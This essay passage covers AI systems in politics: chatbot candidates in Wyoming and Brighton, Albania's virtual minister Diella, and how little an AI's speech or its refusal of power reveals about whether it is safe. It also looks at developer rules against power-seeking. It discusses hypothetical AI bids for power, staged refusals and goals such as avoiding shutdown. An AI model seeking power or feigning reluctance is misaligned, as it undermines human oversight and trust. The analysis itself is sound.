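Diella did not stand for election, but at least two people have done so promising to let an AI system decide for them. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a chatbot called VIC, for "virtual integrated citizen". He said VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can hold office, so Miller himself was the legal candidate. OpenAI, whose model he had used, shut down his chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller won 327 of about 11,000 votes, or 3 per cent, in the August primary.

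In Britain's general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could discuss policy with a chatbot at any hour, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament as local people instructed him through the system. He won 179 votes, about 0.3 per cent of those cast.

Miller's proposal was closer to Plato's, because he wanted to hand decisions to something he considered better informed than a human mayor. Endacott used AI mainly to collect voters' opinions, which would make him more like Plato's keeper, who learns what his beast enjoys. Neither result is much evidence of whether voters would accept an AI ruler, because unknown independents usually do badly and nobody ran a similar candidate without a chatbot for comparison. The results do show that heavy press coverage and a fluent chatbot were not enough to win an election.

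### What a system's case for itself can prove

A human candidate's speech gives voters some information about him even if they can't check what he says. He had to prepare it or find someone who could, and he may stumble when a rival questions him. Fluency is a much weaker signal in a language model, which can produce a polished speech on almost any subject in seconds. A system that would govern badly could make the same speech as one that would govern well.

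The same model can also produce arguments for the other side on request, as Claude did in the quiz experiment. Albania's opposition could have asked a model for an eloquent three-minute speech arguing that software must never be a minister. Which speech parliament heard would have depended on who gave the instructions, so a model's speech in favor of its own appointment is no evidence that the appointment was wise.

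Hearing both speeches would have been more useful, because each would have contained reasons that members could check. The second might have covered the citizenship rule or the question of who could alter the software. Questions would also have helped, since a chatbot, unlike a written speech, can answer follow-ups. Members would have learned something about Diella's abilities if it had answered a procurement lawyer's questions about real tenders, provided the lawyer, not the government, chose the tenders.

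A system that declines power might seem more trustworthy. Plato thought a city is governed best when its future rulers are the least eager to rule (*Republic* 520d), and in the Essex experiment, people who volunteered to manage did no better than those chosen by lot. In its speech, Diella made a similar gesture by saying it had come to help people, not replace them.

Anyone can pretend not to want power. When Mark Antony offered Julius Caesar a crown in 44 BC, Caesar refused it in front of a crowd, and some Romans suspected the two had staged the scene. Refusing is even easier for a chatbot, because its developer can train it to refuse or its sponsor can write the refusal into a script.

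A refusal of power is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is safe to trust with it, but a bid for power could be stronger evidence that the system is unsafe. Suppose that half of all systems are safe, and that 95 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones decline power when someone offers it. A refusal then raises the chance that a system is safe only from 50 to 54 per cent, while an acceptance lowers it to 20 per cent. This applies only when nobody has told the system what to say. If a government has asked for a speech in favour of its virtual minister, readers can learn what the government wants from the speech, but hardly anything about the system.

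### Developers' rules about power

Some developers publish rules that discourage their models from seeking power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways. If Claude is becoming convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should take this as a sign that it has been "compromised or manipulated". Anthropic also says that, for now, it wants to avoid giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back.

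The rule about becoming convinced is unusual in requiring the model to distrust an argument because of its conclusion. That would be a bad habit in most subjects, but it makes sense here if mistaken or dishonest arguments for giving someone great power are much more common than sound ones, and if acting on a bad one could do permanent damage. A model that follows the rule will sometimes reject a good argument, but people can still consider that argument and act on it themselves.

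OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* likewise tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or credentials.

Neither set of rules would clearly have prohibited Diella's appointment, which an elected prime minister authorised and could withdraw. The rules could also permit speeches like the one in parliament. Anthropic's constitution does not count a persuasive essay that Claude writes on request as lying, because the essay is not a sincere assertion. A model could therefore follow its developer's rules and seek no power, yet still write an excellent speech for a government arguing that a machine should be a minister.
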